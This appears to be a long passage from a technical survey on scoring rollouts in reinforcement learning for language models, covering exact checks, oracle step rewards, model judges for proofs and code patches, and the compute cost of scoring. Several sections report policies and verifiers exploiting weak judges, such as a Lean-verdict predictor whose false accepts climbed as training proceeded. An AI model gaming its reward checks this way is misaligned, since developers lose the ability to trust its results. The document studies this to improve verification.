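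False rejects occur when more than one final state is acceptable. If the customer does not say how she wants to pay, two agents may properly choose different payment methods, but only one will match the expected database. Yao and colleagues prevented this by writing each task so that only one outcome was possible. They drafted the customer's instructions, watched an agent attempt the task and removed any ambiguity they found. For the shop, they ran each task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with few or no successes. This preparation takes considerable human work, although the comparison is quick.

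The simulated customer can also cause false rejects, because an agent cannot reach the expected state if the customer leaves out a necessary detail. Cai and colleagues use a language model to identify rollouts that failed for this reason and exclude them from the update.

Another approach is to test only the properties that matter. Chang and colleagues trained on tasks from the AgentWorldModel collection, where each task has its own verification function. In one task, the agent must create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A function that checks the tracks can accept a playlist with any title, whereas an exact comparison would require the title in the stored answer. But the function will miss an agent that deleted one of the user's other playlists unless it checks those too. An exact comparison would catch the deletion. The tests in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, cover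 both task completion and unintended changes, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

Chang and colleagues kept only tasks that their policy or a stronger model had passed at least once. This removes tasks whose checks reject every solution, but it cannot detect checks that accept wrong solutions. A second filter removed tasks that the policy nearly always or never solved, leaving about 2,000 of the original 10,000.

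### Checking each step

An environment can stop some harmful steps as they happen. In τ-bench, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as airline baggage allowances, exist only in the written policy, and the tools accept actions that break them.

A program can also reward each step. This helps because an agent may take dozens of actions before it gets a single reward, and GRPO would otherwise apply the same advantage to all of them. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, rewarded every action in three puzzle games for which a program, which they call an oracle, can compute good moves. An action earns +1 if it is among the oracle's preferred moves, 0 if it is another legal move and −1 if it is invalid.

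The oracle works differently in each game:

- In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The oracle searches possible sequences of moves for the shortest solutions, and every first move on a shortest solution earns +1.
- In Sudoku, the oracle has the completed grid. It prefers correct digits in cells where only one digit is possible, or otherwise in the cells with the fewest possibilities. A correct digit elsewhere earns 0, and a wrong one earns −1.
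- In Minesweeper, the oracle considers every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. If 12 arrangements fit and three of them put a mine in a certain square, the risk there is 25%. The oracle prefers squares that are certainly safe or certainly mined, which the player can reveal or flag. If there are none, it prefers the square with the lowest risk.

The Minesweeper oracle has no access to the mines' true locations, so a reckless guess earns no step reward even if it succeeds. The guess could still help win the game and earn an outcome reward.

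At each position, the policy proposes four moves. The oracle scores all four, and the training algorithm compares them with one another instead of comparing complete games. If the scores are +1, 0, 0 and −1, their mean is 0, so training makes the first move more likely and the last less likely. The system then plays one of the highest-scoring moves and repeats this from the new position.

The table gives the percentage of games that Qwen3-4B won and the time the oracle took. "Outcome reward" means GRPO with a reward only for winning.

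| Game | Before training | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Oracle playing alone | Oracle time per step | Oracle time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 | 100 | 98 ms | 1.13 s |
| Sudoku | 0 | 29.0 | 80.6 | 100 | 0.065 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.6 | 78.6 | 0.46 ms | 2.1 ms |

Even in Sokoban, scoring adds only about a second to an update that requires at least 256 responses from the model. But the puzzles are small. A 5×5 Minesweeper board with five mines has only 53,130 arrangements, and the number rises steeply with board size. Without an oracle, developers can estimate the value of a position by having the policy finish the game from it several times. Yuan and colleagues tried this with three continuations per position, and in all three cases the resulting model won fewer games than one trained with the outcome reward.

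Step rewards account for only part of the gains, because playing the best of four proposed moves also leads the policy to better positions during training. In Sokoban, training with step rewards but without selecting the best move or comparing moves from the same position gave 22.6%, well above the 12.2% from the outcome reward. The two main methods also used different amounts of computing, and the paper's error estimates cover repeated tests of a trained model but not repeated training runs.

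Step rewards depend heavily on the oracle. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the rewards of +1 and 0 for a random 20% of legal Sokoban moves, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% swapped it was 16.8%, so the harm did not grow steadily with the error rate. Even a correct Sokoban oracle gives 0 to moves that depart from the shortest solutions, although a check of the final state would accept a longer route that solves the puzzle.

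No program can compute the right next action in customer service. Yuan and colleagues instead gave another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the reference solution and had it propose three actions at each point in tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A program could check whether the policy's tool calls matched one of the three, but checking its messages to the customer required a language model. Policies trained this way succeeded on 46.4% of held-out airline tasks and 55.3% of held-out shop tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for policies trained with the outcome reward.

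## Using a model as the verifier when execution is impossible or expensive

Programs can't check many kinds of output, including a customer-service agent's messages, proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and open-ended answers such as summaries or advice, which have no single reference to match. For these tasks, the only automatic verifier is a model judge.

Developers also use model judges where a program could do the checking but would take a lot of work to set up or a long time to run. Before a test runner can score patches for a software project, someone has to build a container with the right version of every dependency, find the relevant tests, and write scripts to run them and interpret the results. Many private and older projects have too few tests, or no environment that anyone can reproduce. Others have a working environment, but each check is slow. A judge avoids the setup and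 the slow checks, but running it also takes compute.

### The cost of a verdict in tokens

Most of the work in a rollout goes into generating tokens one after another, and a judge that reasons before it decides does the same kind of work. Suppose a response is L tokens long, and a judge of the policy's size writes J tokens per verdict and gives k verdicts on each response. Then:

tokens written in scoring ÷ tokens written in the rollout = kJ ÷ L

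For an 8,000-token response, a judge that generates four verdicts of 4,000 tokens each produces 16,000 tokens, twice as many as the policy. Scoring can therefore take more compute than generating the response, even when no code runs.

The judge also has to read the response. Reading costs less per token than writing because a GPU can process a whole input in parallel. Commercial prices give a rough idea of the difference. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. At those prices, reading the 8,000-token response four times costs as much as writing 5,300 tokens, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.7. If the system stores the processed response and reuses it for the later verdicts, the ratio is about 2.2. A judge that sees only the final answer, without the reasoning, has less to read.

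The same paper gives realistic values for J. When GPT-5.4 mini graded proofs directly, it wrote 3,900 tokens per proof on average. A more careful procedure, which splits each proof into blocks and checks them separately, took 26,000 tokens. The table uses these values, rounding the first to 4,000, for responses of 8,000 and 50,000 tokens. The 50,000-token length is the limit that Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) set in *QED-Nano* when they trained a small model to write olympiad proofs.

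| Response (L) | Tokens per verdict (J) | Verdicts (k) | Scoring tokens ÷ rollout tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | 4,000 | 16 | 1.28 |
| 50,000 | 26,000 | 1 | 0.52 |

When the judge and the policy differ in size, the ratio needs a correction, because the arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this approximation for both generators and verifiers. A judge five times the policy's size multiplies the ratio by five. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge during training is a frozen copy of the initial policy, so no correction is needed. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B as the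 judge. In preliminary tests, the 20B model did nearly as well as the 120-billion-parameter version and returned verdicts sooner.

When rollouts are long, judging can take a small share of the compute, even with large models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a model to write proofs of up to 131,072 tokens, including its reasoning. The run used 128 nodes to generate rollouts, 128 to update the model and 16 for the judge, about 6% of the total. That is the judge's share of the machines, which may differ from its share of the computation because its GPUs can sit idle while waiting for rollouts.

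### A trained verifier for proofs

NVIDIA took most of its reward design from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for proofs written in prose, then used its verdicts as the reward for a model that writes them. The verifier needs no reference solution.

To train the verifier, mathematicians scored a sample of proofs that a language model had written for 17,503 problems from an online mathematics forum. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned through reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof, ending in a score. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

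A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier produced both averages, and the verifier was trained to raise its ratings, so part of the gain may reflect the meta-verifier's mistakes.

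The proof-writing model has to grade itself as well. It writes a proof, an analysis of that proof and a score, and receives:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis

The verifier supplies the proof score and also rates the analysis. The accuracy term is 1 minus the distance between the model's own score and the verifier's. If the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows:

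| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming that it succeeded. Scoring this way takes more compute because every rollout needs one verdict on the proof and another on the model's analysis of it. NVIDIA kept only the proof score. Shao and colleagues do not report how many verdicts they used per proof during training, so the token ratio for their run is unknown.

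They do report how many verdicts they used in tests of the finished model. They took a majority vote of eight verdicts on each proof from a single attempt, and of 32 on each revised proof. For the hardest problems, they began with 64 proofs and 64 verdicts on each, or 4,096 verdicts per problem before any revision. The search ended early only if a proof passed all 64. With this method, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to mathematicians who assessed the final proofs.

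Extra verdicts help because a single reading often misses a subtle flaw. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of identifying a certain flaw, the chance that at least one identifies it is 57% with eight verdicts and 99.9% with 64. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each verdict has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a correct proof, 64 verdicts will produce at least one false alarm on 73% of correct proofs.

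Shao and colleagues used meta-verification to remove the false alarms when labelling new training data for the verifier. They generated many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. They say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

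### When judges share a mistake

The calculation above assumed independent verdicts, but one model's verdicts tend to share the same mistakes. Moshkov and colleagues measured this on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which proofs were correct. They tested three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as judges: the released model, one fine-tuned on examples of proofs and verdicts, and one trained by reinforcement learning.

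| Judges | Votes needed to accept | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| RL-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned and released | 16 of 16 | 3.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned and RL-trained | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Fine-tuned and RL-trained | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

The released model accepted nearly a third of the wrong proofs even when acceptance required eight unanimous votes. The benefit of extra votes depends on which model casts them. The fine-tuned judge accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding eight votes from the RL-trained judge removed six of these, while adding eight from the released model removed only two.

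NVIDIA used the strictest of the two-model panels to search for solutions in the 2026 olympiad. A false reject does little harm there because the search can return to the proof later, but a false accept ends the search. In training, though, a judge that rejected four out of five correct proofs would leave many groups on hard problems with no successes.

The strict panel accepted one proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached an answer refuted by a counterexample. All 24 votes from the three versions gave it full marks. At the olympiad, NVIDIA's judges and the outside jury both put the system's total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from two problems that both sets of models scored too high.

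More votes may also be a poor use of tokens. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares voting with a structured procedure that breaks a proof into parts, proposes possible errors and tests whether each is real. Both methods had a budget of about 128,000 tokens per proof, counting tokens read as well as written, and were set to reject 5% of correct proofs. Voting caught 41.4% of the wrong proofs and the structured procedure caught 86.2%, or 94.8% with a specially trained model for the final test. This token budget is more than two and a half times the length of the longest rollout in *QED-Nano*, so it suits the final check of an important proof better than the scoring of every rollout.

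### Judging a patch without running it

To avoid building a container for every software project, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, developed a judge that inspects the code without running it. It takes the issue, the patch under review and a reference patch known to be correct, and it works in three steps:

1. From the issue and the reference patch, the model writes two to four questions. They may ask where the fix should take effect, how the corrected code should behave, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break.
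2. For each question, a separate copy of the model explores the project with search commands that cannot change any files. It returns an answer with the relevant passages of code.
3. The model reads the answers with both patches and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The reward is the probability it assigns to 1, averaged over two complete passes.

In one example, a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib correctly fixed a colour setting but looked quite different from the reference patch. The DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier judge that never opens the project, scored it 0.035. Dockerless found that the patch covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

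Training Dockerless still depends on execution. Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, go through the same three steps on patches with known test results, drawn from 3,700 issues. They kept the examples in which GLM-5's verdict matched the test results and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B.

Accuracy here is how often a correct patch scores higher than an incorrect one, with correctness determined by tests. Guessing would give 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on patches from SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python issues, and 72.1% on a set that covers several programming languages. GPT-5.4, without special training or access to the project, reached 75.9% and 59.5% respectively. Exploring the project accounts for only part of the lead. Dockerless still reached 78.3% on the Python patches when it asked no questions, and it did slightly worse with six or eight questions than with four.

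Zeng and colleagues then trained coding agents with different rewards, all from the same starting model. The table shows the percentage of issues each agent resolved on three benchmarks.

| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

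Training with Dockerless came within 1.3 points of training on test results on every benchmark, but the experiment could hardly have separated a good reward from a mediocre one. The run lasted only 50 steps, and even training on test results added just 1.8 points on Verified, less than the standard error of about 2.2 points for each score on its 500 problems. The comparison also does not isolate the reward, because the agents trained on test results worked in full containers, where they could run the project's code, while the others had only a minimal system.

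Dockerless made a larger difference at an earlier stage, when Zeng and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning examples. Training on a random 4,000 of the 16,000 rollouts they had collected without project containers gave 44.3% on the multilingual benchmark, while training on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest gave 47.7%. An agent fine-tuned on rollouts from full containers reached 48.3%. That agent did better by 7 points on Rust and 13 on C, perhaps because it had seen compiler errors that the other agent had to infer from the source code.

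The judge added little waiting time. Across 7,680 rollouts, the policy took an average of 2,308 seconds to finish a rollout, while scoring took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of the three rewards was used. Dockerless, the slowest judge, took about 180 seconds, or 7.2% of the total time.

That percentage measures elapsed time, and the share of GPU work may be larger because the explorations run in parallel. Each rollout can require up to eight explorations, since there are two passes with up to four questions each. In the judge's training data, each exploration took between 4 and 30 turns, while the policy had a limit of 150 turns for the whole task.

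### Training code verifiers of different sizes

A smaller judge costs less per token, so developers need to know how much accuracy they lose by using one. In *Aletheia* (2026), Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych trained code verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each verifier received a competition problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passed all the tests, and had to identify that program without running any of them.

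They compared the full method, GRPO with long reasoning, with versions that each lacked one component. One learned from a fixed set of verdicts instead of new ones sampled during training. Another learned only from correct verdicts, and a third left out long reasoning. The figures are average accuracy over four test sets, where random guessing would score about 32%.

| Training method | Token limit | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
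|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16,384 | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Fixed set of verdicts | 16,384 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Correct verdicts only | 16,384 | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Full method | 4,096 | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| No long reasoning | 4,096 | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh verdicts matter most for the smallest model, which drops below chance without them, while the largest loses less than seven points. Long reasoning helps the largest model most, adding eight points at the same token limit, compared with about two points or less for the two smaller models. Learning from wrong verdicts adds 12 to 13 points at every size.

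Allowing longer verdicts helped more than collecting additional ones. Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 improved the largest verifier by 18 points, though the cost of a training step rose from about $9 to $37. Taking eight votes from a finished verifier brought only small gains and never made up for a missing component.

The verifiers were weakest on programs that were nearly right. When the wrong programs passed 70–90% of the tests, the full method's accuracy was 41%, 53% and 67% for the three sizes. These cases become more common as a policy improves, since its failures pass more of the tests. The task was easier than scoring rollouts in one respect, because every list contained a correct program, while a group of rollouts may contain none. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use their verifiers to train a policy, because doing so for so many variants would have taken too much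 compute. They warn that a policy might learn to exploit the verifiers.

### Less waiting, more false accepts

That risk is easiest to measure when an exact but slow check exists. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write proofs in Lean. Scoring the 1,024 proofs in a batch took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second training step. Adding processors barely helped, because scoring wasn't finished until the slowest proofs in the batch had been checked.

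They therefore trained models to predict Lean's verdict. Their best predictor has two stages. First, a model with 8 billion parameters accepts or rejects each proof in a single token. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, then copies each accepted proof while inserting the messages it predicts Lean would produce, and accepts the proof if it reaches the end without predicting an error. Lean and the predictor start on each batch at the same time. The predictor finishes after about 90 seconds, when Lean has returned about 43% of its verdicts. The system keeps those verdicts and uses predictions for the rest.

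A training step now took 720 seconds instead of 1,050. The resulting model proved 62.2% of benchmark theorems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for one trained on Lean's verdicts alone. Giving Lean less time per proof saved as much time but lowered the result to 59.8%. The predictor also corrected some false rejects. Milikic and colleagues rechecked proofs that had run out of time. Of those that Lean could then decide, 58% were valid, and the predictor had accepted 80% of the valid ones.

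The predictor became less reliable as the policy trained against it, however. Its rate of false accepts on the policy's proofs rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. Two cheaper predictors fared much worse:

| Predictor | Proofs per second on one GPU | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark (%) | False accepts at step 250 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (0.4B) | 264 | 58.6 | 99.6 |
| Single-token verdict (8B) | 4.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
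| Two stages (8B and 4B) | 3.5 | 87.8 | 28.9 |

By the end, the fastest predictor accepted nearly every invalid proof. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs therefore poorly predicts how it will perform as a reward, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. The published accuracies of Dockerless and the *Aletheia* verifiers were all measured on fixed sets. A policy can also exploit weak tests, but a developer can fix a test suite by adding the missing case. Fixing a judge usually requires new labelled examples and more training.

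Milikic and colleagues could see the decline because they had Lean to check the predictions, and its verdicts on 43% of the rollouts may also have limited the damage. They expect prediction to help less where developers have many more processors for Lean. Developers of a project without a working container can't check predictions by running the code, so they would have to review a sample of patches by hand. For proofs in prose, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier between rounds on new proofs from the improved policy, including proofs with flaws that a single verdict might miss.

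## What share of training goes to scoring

In Milikic and colleagues' work, checking proofs in Lean took about 40% of each training step, while scoring with Dockerless took 7.2% of the time needed to produce and score a rollout. Both figures measure elapsed time, not the number or cost of the machines used. Scoring that barely delays training can still occupy thousands of processors.

Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest published evidence that scoring now costs as much as generating. They report that scoring for ByteDance's most processor-intensive jobs can occupy hundreds of thousands of CPUs at once, at a cost comparable to training itself. In most other published measurements, generation takes the largest share. The results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because the studies measure different things.

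### Four measures

There are at least four ways to express the share of training that goes to scoring:

- Time added to a training step is how much longer the step takes because the system has to wait for rewards. Scoring one rollout while the policy is still writing others adds nothing.
- Machine time is the number of processors multiplied by the seconds they work. An hour on one core of an ordinary processor and an hour on a GPU are very different amounts of computing, so they need separate totals.
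- Money is machine time multiplied by price, plus the cost of machines that stand reserved but idle. Prices differ even among GPUs. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLART*, which describes a training system built at Alibaba, put the cost of Nvidia's H800 at 2.85 times that of its H20.
- Electrical power matters because a data centre has a fixed supply, and power for ordinary processors is not available for GPUs.

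The share also depends on which work counts as scoring. Before the rollout, the system downloads a container image and starts the sandbox. During the rollout, an agent may run a project's tests several times to check its own work, which is environment execution. Final scoring begins after the rollout ends, for example when the verifier runs the same tests on the finished patch. These three stages run mostly on CPUs, and published breakdowns often combine them. A developer deciding how many CPUs to rent needs the combined figure, but only final scoring counts as computing the reward.

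### ByteDance's CUDA job

Zhu and colleagues analysed 50 steps of a run in which the policy learned to write CUDA code, with up to 16,000 tokens per rollout. Each step had 2,048 rollouts and took more than 600 seconds. Compiling a program normally took about 50 seconds on a worker with four processor cores. If every rollout contained a program to compile, the work in one step would be:

2,048 programs × 50 seconds = 102,400 worker-seconds

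That is about 410,000 core-seconds. Running a compiled program took a few seconds on a GPU, so at four seconds each, the step would also need about 8,200 GPU-seconds. The paper's charts show measured totals of roughly the same size, with about 40,000 to 120,000 seconds of compilation and about 2,000 to 8,000 seconds of execution per step.

This work would keep 171 compile workers (683 cores) and 14 GPUs busy if it were spread evenly over 600 seconds, but the programs arrive unevenly. For about half of each step, none arrive because the trainer is updating the policy or the first rollouts are still unfinished. Arrivals then climb to a peak of more than 180 per ten seconds and fall slowly as the longest rollouts finish.

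At 18 arrivals per second, with each program occupying a worker for 50 seconds, the system needs 900 compile workers, or 3,600 cores, to start every program immediately. The same calculation gives 72 GPUs. Both figures are more than five times the average need. This estimate assumes that the peak rate lasts at least 50 seconds, so a shorter burst would need fewer machines. It also assumes normal running times, but some programs run until they reach a time limit, which is 120 seconds for compilation and 60 seconds for execution, and they hold their machines for much longer.

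Zhu and colleagues do not give the size of the trainer, so the comparison here assumes it has 128 GPUs, each costing $2.50 an hour and drawing 700 watts. It also assumes that a processor core costs $0.04 an hour and draws 4 watts. The table shows how much scoring uses in one 600-second step by each measure.

| Measure | Scoring | Trainer or whole step | Scoring as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
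| Time added to the step | 54 seconds | 600 seconds | 9 |
| GPU time | 8,200 GPU-seconds | 76,800 GPU-seconds | 11 |
| Core time | 410,000 core-seconds | – | – |
| Electricity for machines in use | 2.0 kWh | 14.9 kWh | 14 |
| Money for machines in use | $10 | $53 | 19 |
| Money for machines reserved for the peak | $54 | $53 | 101 |

The same job could therefore support a claim that scoring takes 9% of training or that it costs as much as training. The added time is short because only the last program to finish delays the step. If that program came close to both time limits, the delay would be 180 seconds, or 30% of the step. The two money rows differ so much only because of idle machines. A trainer twice as large would halve every percentage except the first.

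GPUs account for more than half of the $10, although compilation takes over twelve times as long as execution. At these prices, a GPU costs about 60 times as much per hour as a CPU core, so a few seconds of exclusive GPU use cost more than compiling for 50 seconds on four cores.

Zhu and colleagues claim only that the demand for scoring resources in CUDA tasks is "approaching" the trainer's. Their stronger claim, about hundreds of thousands of CPUs, concerns other jobs. That scale is plausible. At the assumed prices, 200,000 cores cost $8,000 an hour, as much as 3,200 GPUs, and companies do train on clusters of that size. But this calculation counts each CPU as a single core, and a whole server processor contains many. The paper does not identify the jobs or the trainer, or state whether the comparison covers machines in use or machines reserved. All of its experiments use the CUDA job. The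 claim comes from people who run these systems, but nobody outside the company can check it.

### Why the load grows as the policy improves

In the CUDA job, processor time and GPU time per step both rose during training. At first, many rollouts contained no usable program, and many of the others contained programs that failed to compile. As the policy improved, more programs reached the GPU. The number that ran but failed or gave wrong results rose and then fell, while the number of correct programs kept growing.

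The load grows fastest in the later stages because each stage receives only the programs that pass the one before it. Suppose that early in training 40% of the 2,048 rollouts in a batch contain a program to compile, and half of those programs compile. The system compiles 819 programs and runs 410 on the GPU. If the proportions later rise to 95% and 90%, it compiles 1,946 and runs 1,751. With the batch still at 2,048 rollouts, the compilation load is 2.4 times as large as before and the GPU load is 4.3 times as large.

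Zhu and colleagues expect this pattern wherever scoring has several stages. It should also appear in a test runner that stops at the first failed test, since better programs get through more of the tests. Other changes in the policy shorten scoring. If the policy writes fewer endless loops, fewer programs run until the time limit, and if it is rewarded for speed, its programs finish sooner.

For agents, the growth may be in the work done before final scoring. When Chen and colleagues trained the open model GLM-5 on software repair, tool calls rose from 20 to 51 over the run. The agent spent more time in its environment, while the final tests for a given issue would have stayed the same. In either case, a breakdown of a few early training steps can miss much of the eventual load.

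### Measurements in which generation dominates

Gao and colleagues timed a software-repair run with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Five steps without environment failures averaged 366 seconds each. Generation took 54% of that time (198 seconds), updating the policy 23% (84 seconds) and environment start-up 15% (55 seconds). Everything else took the remaining 8%, or about 29 seconds. The breakdown doesn't list final scoring separately, so scoring probably added no more than 29 seconds per step.

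Starting environments took longer than final scoring, and the time it took was less predictable. In five other steps, some environments failed to start properly, and the average step time rose to 513 seconds. Starting environments took 78% of the rollout time in those steps. Such failures affected about one step in ten in Alibaba's production runs. At that rate, the average step would take 381 seconds, only 4% longer than a normal one, but each affected step leaves GPUs idle for more than two extra minutes.

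In the same run, Gao and colleagues reserved four of the 32 GPUs, or 12.5%, for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Those four GPUs had an average utilisation of only 7.4%, so scoring used less than 1% of the run's total GPU capacity.

The pattern is similar for larger models. Chen and colleagues carried out four software-repair runs, three with versions of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one with GLM-5. Across the four runs, the GPUs that update the policy spent between 30% and 74% of their time waiting for rollouts. This waiting includes the model's own inference as well as code execution, and Chen and colleagues identify inference as the largest part of the time needed to produce a rollout in the 30% and 74% runs. The 74% is also partly due to easy tasks, because the system discarded the many groups in which every rollout passed.

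In a third run, sandboxes did become the bottleneck. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took up to an hour. They reduced the number to 96, which made generation inefficient. The cause was a resource limit on their account with Modal, the sandbox provider, and large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably after Modal raised it. The delay is therefore little evidence of the normal overhead of running code.

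Other measurements separate rollouts from policy updates but don't break the rollouts down further. In *PEARL* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the time on software repair, even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates. The paper estimates that even with unlimited GPUs for rollouts, an average rollout would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for an update, because the agent has to write each action and wait for its result before writing the next. Extra GPUs cannot remove the time spent waiting for the environment, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the 216 seconds that was. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that rollouts took over 70% of the time for agents in two simple simulated environments.

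The length of the model's answers explains much of the variation between tasks. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training and found that rollouts took more than 80% of the time on programming, where answers averaged 9,329 tokens. They took 30–40% on some video-understanding tasks, where answers averaged 167 tokens. If scoring took place after the rollouts, as it usually did in older systems, scoring and policy updates together took less than 20% of the programming run.

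In theorem proving, checking can take longer than generation. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters to write Lean proofs one step at a time. The model produced each step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for Lean to check it on a CPU. GPU utilisation was below 10%. Lean's checks were a source of reward, but they were also environment execution during the rollout, because Lean's response to each step determined what the model had to prove next.

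When GPU utilisation is low in a system like this, most of the money pays for an idle GPU, not for checking. At the prices assumed earlier, one GPU costs as much as 62 processor cores, so a developer could add dozens of Lean checkers for the price of the idle GPU and work on many proofs at once. Li and Shi recommend this and describe the imbalance as a feature of the workload, not a fundamental limit.

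The table sets these measurements beside the two that give scoring the largest share.

| Source | Model and task | Hardware | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, *DistRS* | Unnamed processor-intensive jobs | Hundreds of thousands of CPUs for scoring | Overall cost of scoring | Comparable to training |
| Milikic and colleagues | Lean proofs, checked when complete | GPUs, with Lean on ordinary processors | Elapsed time for final scoring | About 40% of a step |
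| Li and Shi | Qwen3 4B and 30B, Lean proofs checked at each step | GPUs, with Lean on ordinary processors | GPU utilisation | Below 10% |
| Gao and colleagues, *ROLLART* | Qwen3-8B, software repair | 32 H800 GPUs | Elapsed time in a step | Generation 54%, update 23%, start-up 15% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, software repair | 256 H200 GPUs | Time to produce a rollout | Mostly model inference |
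| Chen and colleagues | GLM-5, software repair | 256 H200 GPUs | Time to produce a rollout | Mostly model inference |
| Zhu and colleagues, *PEARL* | Qwen3-8B, software repair | 40 GPUs | Elapsed time, including the environment | Rollouts 81.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, *ROSE* | Qwen3-8B and 32B, simulated environments | 16 H800 GPUs | Elapsed time, including the environment | Rollouts over 70% |
| Zhou and colleagues, *RL in the Wild* | Programming | A800 and H800 GPUs | Elapsed time | Rollouts over 80% |

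Only the first row concerns money. The other rows are good evidence that final scoring seldom delays a software-repair run much, but weaker evidence about what scoring costs, because they leave out the price of the ordinary processors.

### Evidence from electrical power

Data-centre construction gives a rough idea of how many CPUs large developers expect to need. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) describes a site that Microsoft built for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. The CPU and storage building accounts for 14% of the combined power.

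Scoring uses an unknown part of that 14%. The building also stores and processes the data that the GPUs produce, and ordinary processors prepare text and video for pre-training. If scoring and environments used a third of the building's power, they would account for about 5% of the total. The GPU cluster may also do work other than reinforcement learning, which would make their share of reinforcement learning higher. The GPU servers also contain ordinary processors, usually one for every two to four GPUs, and any scoring on those would count towards the 295 megawatts.

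The CPUs' share of power can also understate their share of spending. At the prices and wattages assumed for the CUDA job, a dollar buys 25 hours on a CPU core, which use 100 watt-hours, or 24 minutes on a GPU, which use 280 watt-hours.

Wong and Patel expect the ratio of CPU power to GPU power to rise because GPU performance per watt is improving much faster than CPU performance per watt. They also report that leading AI companies are short of CPUs for reinforcement learning and are competing with cloud providers to buy them. Both work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on this market. A shortage is evidence that demand has grown faster than supply, but this could happen even if scoring remained a small share of a rapidly growing budget.

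### The cost of writing tasks and tests

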